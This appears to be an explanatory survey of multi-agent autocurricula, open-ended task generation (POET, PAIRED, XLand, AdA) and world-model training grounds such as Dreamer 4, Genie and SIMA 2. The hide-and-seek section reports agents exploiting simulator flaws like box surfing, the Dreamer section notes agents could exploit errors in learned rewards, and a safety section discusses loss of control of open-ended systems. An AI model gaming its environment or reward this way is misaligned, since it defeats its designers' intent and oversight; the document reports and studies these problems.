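"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" (Leibo et al., 2019) calls the labour of inventing enough interesting environments "the problem problem". Its proposed solution is the autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because several learners keep adapting to each other. When one changes its strategy, the others' old strategies may stop working, and they have to explore without anyone rewarding them for exploring. Self-play in Go is a two-player example. Cooperation can have the same effect. If herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals until the grass is gone. A rule that punishes overgrazing solves this but creates a new problem, because everyone would prefer somebody else to do the punishing.

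OpenAI tested the competitive form of the idea with a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider got a reward of +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for leaving the play area and got no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

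The agents went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| Forts | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | After about 25 million games |
| Ramps | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million games later |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 10 million games later |
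| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | After about 380 million games in total |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible only because a flaw in the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could move the box too. This skill would be useless to a real robot. The agents also exploited other flaws. Some hiders fled the play area, carrying boxes as shields, and others took advantage of inaccuracies in the physics engine. Competing agents are good at finding whatever their environment permits, including behaviour its designers would have ruled out.

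The sequence also depended on choices people made. With less variation in the starting layouts, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes ended up just holding boxes in front of themselves. Agents trained on too few examples at a time never reached ramp defence.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had gained any general skill by training them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared them with agents that started untrained and with agents that had practised by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. In building a shelter around a cylinder, they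 reached the same score as the agents that started untrained but took a little longer.

That last result is surprising, because the hiders had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned each skill too closely tied to the rest of the game to reuse it separately. The tests were small, mostly with three training runs per method, but they used the same objects and controls as hide-and-seek, which should have made transfer easy. More varied training might help, and DeepMind later tried this with XLand, a 3D world that generates many different games.

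Baker and colleagues also thought their version of hide-and-seek would probably not go beyond the six stages. Leibo and colleagues had warned that an autocurriculum may stop producing new strategies or keep relearning old ones. In their account, people escaped this because human culture preserves inventions, so each generation can build on those of the last. The frozen players in AlphaStar's league serve a similar purpose, but new agents only practise against them and don't inherit their skills.

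### Where competition is not enough

In hide-and-seek and Dota 2, agents cooperated with teammates that ran on the same policy. In the board game Diplomacy, they must cooperate with strangers who are also rivals. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Armies of equal strength block each other, so players need allies to support their attacks, and a supporting order works only if it matches the attack exactly.

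Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without conversation between players. Like AlphaZero, it learned from self-play alone. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so DORA started with a short list of promising ones, made small changes to the orders of neighbouring units, and kept any new combination that was better than those on the list.

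DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which is much harder to play. But a program trained to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it, much as adversarial programs beat KataGo at Go.

The results were very different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one DORA agent in games with six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games. Players of equal strength would average 14.3% of the score each, and DORA got 11%. When they put one SearchBot among six DORA agents, it got 1.1%. Each program scored below average when outnumbered by the other, but SearchBot did far worse. The same happened with two DORA agents from separate training runs. A single copy of one, playing with six copies of the other, scored only 3% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone.

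As a simpler example, suppose two allies can attack a neighbour from the north or from the south, and the attack works only if both choose the same side. "Both north" and "both south" are Nash equilibria, since neither ally gains by switching alone. Self-play will settle on one more or less by accident. An agent that has learned "north" then fails with people who always go south, and more practice with copies of itself only reinforces the habit. This failure can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.

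The researchers got much better results when they started from human games. An agent that began with a network trained on those games, and kept drawing its candidate orders from it, scored 36% against six SearchBots but only 3% against six DORA agents. The human data had therefore steered the agent towards an equilibrium that resembles human play, without making it better at Diplomacy against every opponent.

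Later work built the same preference into the agent's choice of moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises departures from a model of human play. In a simple form, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$, $\tau$ is the human model's policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people go north 80% of the time and south 20%, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If going south is worth 0.1 more, the agent goes south 40% of the time. If it is worth 0.3 more, the agent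 does so 83% of the time. A small advantage doesn't make it abandon human custom, but a large one does.

Agents that converse need human data even more, because agents that invent a language together have no reason to invent English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including private negotiations. The researchers trained its language model on almost 13 million messages from human games. They trained a separate planning component by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. This component predicted what each player would do and chose a plan, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position.

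Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its developers say that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may settle on behaviour that doesn't work with people, even with infinite computing power. Although more computation can find better moves under the rules, it can't determine which of several equally good customs people follow.

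The problem is worse in some games than in others. OpenAI's Dota program had never practised with human teammates, but when OpenAI informally tried it with them, it was surprised at how well this worked. A Dota player who misreads a partner can adjust a second later, whereas a Diplomacy player whose orders don't match a partner's has lost the turn.

DeepMind built a set of tests for this ability called Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to that of a company making self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will mostly meet human drivers, rival makes or one another. Agents train in a simulated world with two to sixteen players. The researchers then replace some of the players with unfamiliar agents that they trained separately, and measure the average reward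 of the original agents, which no longer learn. In some tests the unfamiliar agents are a minority. In others a few of the original agents join a group of unfamiliar ones and have to fit in with its customs, as DORA did. A later version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), also tests agents with unfamiliar players in a world they already know.

The first version had more than 80 tests, many of which involved mixed motives, where the players' interests partly conflict. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. Rewarding every agent for the group's total gives each one a reason to cooperate, but agents trained this way often coped worse with strangers than agents trained for their own reward. This may be because a group with a shared reward can settle into fixed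 roles, which fail once a stranger takes over one of them.

### Societies that run without training

The agents in many newer simulated worlds don't learn in this sense. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and Google put 25 characters, which they called generative agents, in a small simulated town and had a language model decide what each one did. The program stored each character's experiences as written notes and gave the model the relevant ones whenever the character had to act. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and several turned up at the right time. In 2024, the start-up Altera presented Project Sid, which ran up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. In some runs, the agents took up different jobs and voted on tax rules.

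In both projects, the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same throughout. A character could learn during the week only by adding to its notes, and deleting them would have erased what it had learned. The party also drew on what the model had already learned about parties from human writing. Newer societies of language-model agents mostly work this way too. They can be useful for studying how groups of agents behave, but they aren't evidence that living among other agents makes a model more capable. Such evidence would have to come from training that changes the weights, which some developers of language models have begun to do with several agents at once.

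## Can a system keep inventing harder tasks for itself?

Competing agents make an environment harder for one another, but only within its rules. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) argues that however good an agent's opponents become at Go, playing them won't teach it to write poetry or invent mathematics. The task itself has to change for an agent to learn such skills. Researchers have built several systems that produce new tasks as the agent improves. One kept an agent learning for about a month, but no published system has done so indefinitely.

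### Which tasks are worth practising

An agent learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out that an agent in a fixed environment therefore stops learning new strategies once its learning curve levels off.

A simple score covers both cases. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the task's learnability is $p(1-p)$:

| Chance of success, $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
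|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The score, $p(1-p)$, peaks when the agent's success rate $p$ is one half, where its slope, $1-2p$, is zero. It equals the variance of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it measures how much the results of the agent's attempts vary. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the score to choose levels for an agent to practise on, and credits it to Tzannetos and colleagues (2023).

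A program can estimate $p$ by having the agent try a task several times. It has to keep repeating the estimate, because a task that scores 0.25 today may score 0.09 after more training. A task can also score high when there is nothing to learn. An agent guessing coin tosses will succeed half the time however long it trains, which gives the task the highest possible score. The score only ranks existing tasks, so something else has to create new ones.

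### POET: courses and walkers that develop together

POET builds up a collection of obstacle courses and trains a separate agent for each one. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, which earn reward for moving forward and lose 100 points if they fall. Starting from a single flat course, POET repeats three steps:

1. It copies courses that their agents already handle well and changes them at random, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if the agent it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there (solving a course takes 230), and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
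2. It trains every agent a little further on its own course.
3. It tries agents out on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The visits were essential. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied the course and added small stumps, and the agent kept tripping over them until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training on flat ground alone, the crouching agent never learned to stand up and reached only 309.

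Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for about ten days each on 256 processor cores. They then trained new agents directly on some of the courses that POET created and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because an agent loses 100 points if it falls but almost none if it stands still.

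A curriculum that led in small steps from flat ground towards the chosen course did better. With as much training as POET had used, it often worked for the easiest group of courses but not for the two harder groups. When the researchers switched off the visits between courses, POET itself solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

The comparison favours POET, because it had already solved every test course. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The experiment does show that agents can learn to solve a hard task by way of tasks that nobody would have thought to include. But each POET agent specialises in its own course, and the courses vary only in their gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness.

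### PAIRED: choosing tasks by regret

POET generates many courses and discards most of them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to design the tasks. A designer rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to build mazes that can't be solved. So their method, PAIRED, rewards the designer for regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score.

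Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score instead:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ is the layout of the maze, and $U^{\theta}$ is the total reward a policy earns in it. The antagonist's policy is $\pi^A$, and the protagonist's is $\pi^P$. The protagonist is the agent that PAIRED is meant to improve. The designer and the antagonist try to increase the regret, and the protagonist tries to reduce it.

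Suppose that solving a maze faster earns more reward:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short, solved only by the antagonist | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long, solved only by the antagonist | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The designer does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the regret disappears and the designer has to find a harder one.

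Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen. Those trained with PAIRED did best, solving one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a designer whose only goal was to make them fail solved these mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

If all three networks reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy provably has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but training may never reach one. The antagonist is also only a substitute for the best possible player. If neither agent can solve a maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero, and the designer receives the same signal as it would for a maze with no way through.

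Later methods estimate regret without a second agent. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the paper *No Regrets* (2024) found that two common estimates match learnability poorly, and that choosing tasks by $p(1-p)$ directly often works better. Random search also becomes very unlikely to find tasks at the edge of the agent's ability as the agent improves, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out.

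Any curriculum of this kind also distorts the agent's picture of the world. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) proves that this distortion can lead to worse policies when the curriculum changes how often chance events occur. For example, if a simulated road has invisible ice on one day in ten, but the curriculum shows ice half the time because that is when the car crashes, the agent will learn to drive too slowly on ordinary days.

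### XLand and AdA: billions of tasks

DeepMind combined this kind of task selection with a far larger supply of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program assembles each task from a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a layout of floors, ramps and objects. The game gives each player a goal, such as being near the purple cube or putting the yellow sphere on the red floor. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than $10^{16}$ layouts, and the building blocks for goals can be combined into more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

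DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes training five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. Throughout training, a filter kept only tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent. Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps and met 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. In a separate experiment, removing the filter lowered performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%.

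The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, none of which had appeared in training. The rest, such as tasks that required making an opponent pick something up, were impossible for people too. The agent could also play hide and seek and capture the flag without having practised either. But earning some reward is a low standard, since an agent only had to satisfy its goal for one of 900 time steps. DeepMind describes much of the behaviour as general trial and error, in which the agent moves things around until it recognises that it has reached its goal.

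*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdA, the successor, and added rules to XLand under which objects turn into others, for instance when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. AdA often couldn't see these rules and had to discover them by experiment. It got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could improve without any change to its network's weights.

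Bauer and colleagues prepared a pool of 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, and trained their agent, AdA, for 100 billion steps. They concentrated on tasks with high estimated regret, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random. When AdA was given more attempts at unfamiliar tasks, its score rose on over 80% of them. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

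AdA's failures show how much it depended on the tasks in its training pool. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which a player has to use one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Bauer and colleagues also tried showing AdA how a person solves a task, which helped in some cases but couldn't make up for what was missing from the training tasks.

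Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and larger networks gained more from the larger pool. Making the network larger helped less when the tasks were too simple.

### Language models as task designers

POET, PAIRED and XLand all vary settings that people chose beforehand. A program that can write code could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate, but most of the tasks it could write would be pointless. For example, an agent could learn to walk 10 metres, then 10.1, then 10.2, and each task might get a good learnability score at some point.

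*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. It argues that nobody has defined "interesting" precisely, but that language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or only by how fast the agent was learning. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea by having the language model write the environments too. The model proposes a task, writes code for the world and the reward, and judges whether the result is interestingly different from earlier tasks before the agent practises on it.

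*CODE-SHARP* (2026) adds a way for skills to accumulate. Language models write each new skill as a short program that rewards the agent for reaching some state. Each program builds on programs for earlier skills. For instance, a program for making an iron tool could call one for finding iron, so the agent would have to learn only the new step.

These methods remove the fixed list of settings but reintroduce human data. The agent may practise without human examples, but a model trained on human writing selects the tasks. That model may well miss valuable tasks that no person has ever found interesting.

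### What "open-ended" means

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. A system produces a sequence of "artifacts", such as obstacle courses, policies or scientific papers. An observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and tries to predict a later one, number $T$, with error $\ell(t,T)$.

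The system is novel if there is always a less predictable artifact still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Suppose a student has read the first 10 papers from a laboratory. The student's prediction error is 2 for paper 11 and 3 for paper 20, so the work is getting more surprising. After the student has read 19 papers, the error for paper 20 falls to 1.5, so reading more papers has helped. If both patterns continue, the laboratory is open-ended for that student.

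A television showing random static fails the test because, once a viewer has learned what static looks like, it never becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. The test would also rule out the coin toss that gets a perfect learnability score.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it. New aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's progress at Go. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the field still has no rigorous definition of open-ended learning. It also shows that an agent must be able to keep acquiring useful information about its environment to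 keep improving, and that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough.

### Has any system kept going?

No finite experiment could prove that a system will produce new skills forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time limit. They put AdA's limit at about one month of training, after which new abilities started to level off. They attribute this to the size of the network and the limited richness of the tasks. POET's runs ended after ten days, and they expect it to level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe.

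People can raise these limits. AdA handled a wider range of environments when DeepMind's researchers gave it more tasks or a larger network. But people, not the system, added the hidden rules to XLand and enlarged the task pool. DeepMind has since used a neural network to generate worlds for a later agent, SIMA 2. Environments written as code have no such obvious limit, but no published experiment shows that a language model can keep adding useful new tasks to them indefinitely.

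### Is open-endedness enough for superintelligence?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define superhuman AI as AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can, so it has to find solutions that people don't have. A model that only reproduces a fixed set of data can't stay open-ended, because an observer who knows the data well enough will eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. The AI must therefore produce new knowledge by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results, as scientists do.

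The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Hughes and colleagues concede that some fixed collection of data could in principle be enough to train a superintelligence. They think it unlikely that anyone could gather it efficiently in advance, partly because people seldom record how they arrive at discoveries. That makes open-ended training the more practical route, but not the only possible one. The definition also causes a problem. If an AI became so advanced that people could no longer learn from its work, it would stop being open-ended for them, even though it would be just as intelligent.

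Even if open-endedness is necessary for superintelligence, it isn't sufficient, as Hughes and colleagues' own examples show. They count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, but it could only play Go. They also note that amateurs can learn the strategy that beats superhuman Go programs, so a system can keep producing new ideas while overlooking something simple. In a broader field, it might endlessly produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. A superintelligence would also need breadth, reliable checks on its results and some way of telling which discoveries matter.

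### Keeping such a system safe

By the definition above, an open-ended system becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to approve its actions in advance. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the resulting risks, including loss of control and goals that drift from what people intended. Learnability only partly helps. It means that people can understand a discovery once they have seen it, but by then a system that acts in the real world may already have done harm.

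Hughes and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could borrow methods from reinforcement learning that restrict dangerous exploration or penalise side effects. They could use automated tools to explain what the system has learned, or design it to teach its human overseers as it learns. People could also help choose which discoveries the system pursues, as long as it alerts them to unexpected and important ones. Governments would need to be able to change rules quickly.

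Most of these remedies come from work on systems with a fixed objective, which developers can adjust if the system behaves wrongly. An open-ended system often has no fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues offer no experiments showing that the remedies would work on an open-ended system, and they say nobody yet knows how to steer one towards a goal while keeping it open-ended.

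## Can AI-generated worlds serve as training grounds?

POET and XLand could vary only the features their programmers had made adjustable, such as the width of a gap or the colour of a goal object. A world model doesn't need these settings, because it learns from recordings how a scene changes after an action. An agent can practise inside the model's predictions, and one agent trained this way acquired skills that worked in a real video game. The most varied generated worlds are less proven as training grounds. They stay consistent for a few minutes at most, and the main evidence that agents improve in them comes from scores given by a model closely related to the agent.

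### Learning to predict the next frame

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game. Minecraft players dig up blocks and make tools in an endless, randomly generated landscape. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, at 20 frames a second, with their key presses and mouse movements.

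One network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, $z$. A second network, the world model proper, learns to predict these numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It does so by learning to remove noise. Training mixes the true frame $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). The network receives the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions $a$, and has to recover the clean frame. In its basic form, the loss is the squared error:

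$$\lVert f_\theta(\tilde{z}, \tau, a) - z_1 \rVert^2$$

Suppose one of the numbers is 0.8 in the true frame, the noise is −0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.1, and if the network predicts 0.6, its squared error is 0.04. When the noise is heavy, the mixture contains little information about the true number, so the network has to rely on what came before. If the player was hitting a block, for example, the block should now be cracked or gone.

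The program generates each new frame by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. Models of this type typically need 64 or more steps, but Hafner and colleagues trained theirs to take larger steps, so it needs only four. The simulated game runs at 21 frames a second on a single chip, slightly faster than the original game.

Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. The model also receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play. If a player turns away from a house for longer than that, the model may draw a different one when the player turns back. A simulator written as code avoids this problem by storing the house in memory.

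To check Dreamer 4's accuracy, the researchers had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, a large version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. In Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or turned into something else. The researchers chose the tasks and tested their own model, so the result may overstate its accuracy, but the gap to the older models is large.

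Most of the model's knowledge came from video alone. Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. The model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, as judged by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another. This matters because the internet holds a vast amount of video but hardly any records of what the people in it were pressing or moving.

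In another experiment, the model saw video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but action records only from the ordinary one. In the other two dimensions, it still got 76% of the benefit on one of the same two measures and 80% on the other, so it could apply what it had learned about actions to places it had only seen. But a model that had seen no video of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock, generated it poorly.

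### Practising in imagination

After training the world model, Hafner and colleagues added a policy and a reward predictor to it. The policy first learned to imitate the recorded players. The reward predictor learned to recognise when a task had succeeded from a log of events in the recordings, such as a player picking up an item.

Then the agent practised. Each practice run started from a snippet of recorded play. The policy chose an action, the world model predicted the next frame, the reward predictor scored it, and the cycle repeated. A further network estimated the total reward to expect from each moment, $v_t$, and training compared this with the return that the imagined run produced, $R_t$:

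$$A_t = R_t - v_t$$

If $v_t$ was 0.4, training made the action more likely when the run returned 0.55, which was better than expected, and less likely when it returned 0.3. Training used only the sign of $A_t$, so tasks with large rewards didn't outweigh the others. A penalty kept the policy close to the one that imitated people, much like the penalty in the Diplomacy agents.

Neural networks therefore supplied both the next state and the reward, and an agent could learn to exploit mistakes in either. The only way to rule this out is to test the agent outside the generated world. Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer 4 in the actual game 1,000 times. The runs lasted an hour each and started in new worlds with no items. The goal was to get a diamond, which requires a long series of steps, from chopping wood through making stone and iron tools to digging deep underground. Experienced players need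 about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game. An imitation-only agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in imagination made Dreamer 4 more successful and faster than imitation alone did, and the advantage was larger for harder items.

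In the tests, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed sequence of prompts from one intermediate task to the next rather than planning the whole route itself. Its discount factor was 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counted less than 3% as much as an immediate one.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer 4's predecessor, Dreamer 3, which was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Dreamer 3 built its world model from its own play, over as many as 100 million steps in the real game. Dreamer 4 needed no access to the game but depended on thousands of hours of recorded human play. Its success is good evidence that computing power can replace practice in the real environment, but not that it can replace human data. Replacing real practice would be valuable for robots, since a half-trained robot can break things.

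### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game, while DeepMind's Genie models generate new worlds from a description or an image. In December 2024, DeepMind used Genie 2 to create unfamiliar places to test an agent in (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), the project's lead author, Jack Parker-Holder, has described the aim as a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in a physical or simulated body. Move 37 was a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol that startled professional players and turned out to be strong.

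*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced the first Genie model that responded in real time. The model generates a scene from a text prompt at 24 frames a second, and a user can move through the scene and type in events, such as a change of weather. It stores no map or 3D layout and draws every frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. DeepMind says that the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can reproduce details from up to a minute earlier.

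An agent could do little in these worlds except move around. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list this as a limitation, along with poor modelling of several independent agents in one place. Hafner and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, wrote that models like Genie 3 still had trouble simulating the exact physics of objects, which made them less useful for training agents. They couldn't test Genie 3 on their Minecraft tasks because it had only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

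Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced the successor to Genie 3 on 27 October 2026. It has sound, more natural human movement and better physics, and users can add characters or move the camera by typing while the scene runs. Reports differ on how long a scene lasts. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that says up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. But Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute of continuous interaction", compared with the "few minutes" it gave for Genie 3, so by DeepMind's figures the newer model runs for less time. The journalists may have been comparing Genie 4's scene length with Genie 3's one-minute visual memory.

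Even within that minute, details and objects can change or disappear. DeepMind says this drift gets more noticeable the longer a scene runs, after several complicated edits, and as the user moves around. An agent can't learn a 20-minute task like finding a diamond in a world that lasts a minute. If objects vanish at random, it may also learn that things it puts down tend to disappear.

DeepMind is trying to reduce the drift by using its Gemini language models to help keep the scene coherent. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more hybrid systems in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulated world as it runs. These could combine the reliable memory of a coded simulator with the variety of a generated world.

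DeepMind lists training agents among Genie 4's future applications, but it does describe an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a plan for a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. This could produce many examples of successful attempts, but it is a poor test of whether a plan would work, because a caption saying that the robot picks up a cup may lead the model to show a successful grasp even if the grasp would fail in reality.

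DeepMind also calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". The TechRadar opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* replies that making convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. Both statements are about what generated worlds might eventually lead to, but the best evidence on what an agent can learn in them now comes from an experiment with Genie 3.

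### SIMA 2

The agent in that experiment was SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November 2025. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. It receives the picture on the screen and a written instruction, and responds with key presses, mouse movements and, if needed, text. It has no access to the game's internal data.

SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games. The games were Valheim, Satisfactory, No Man's Sky, Hydroneer, Wobbly Life, Goat Simulator 3 and Space Engineers, in which an astronaut mines for materials and builds ships. Most of the data came from people. In one setup, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another carried them out, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused. The agent learned to imitate this play, then went through reinforcement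 learning on tasks that a program could check, for instance by reading a message on the screen. People also suggested most of these tasks.

This training greatly improved performance. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the team had worked hard on the prompts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced human players. So, at least for the Gemini models of 2025, being able to talk about a 3D world wasn't enough to be able to act in one.

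Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar games. In Minecraft, which was not among the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded at least sometimes on 26 of 50 kinds of task, and SIMA 1 on two. People who had never played Minecraft completed about 19% of a sample of the tasks on their first attempt. The SIMA Team warn against reading much into direct comparisons, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly.

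### Practice without human tasks or scores

The SIMA Team then tested whether the agent could improve with no further human demonstrations. They put Gemini models in three roles:

1. A task-setter looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent could probably do from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A reward model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.

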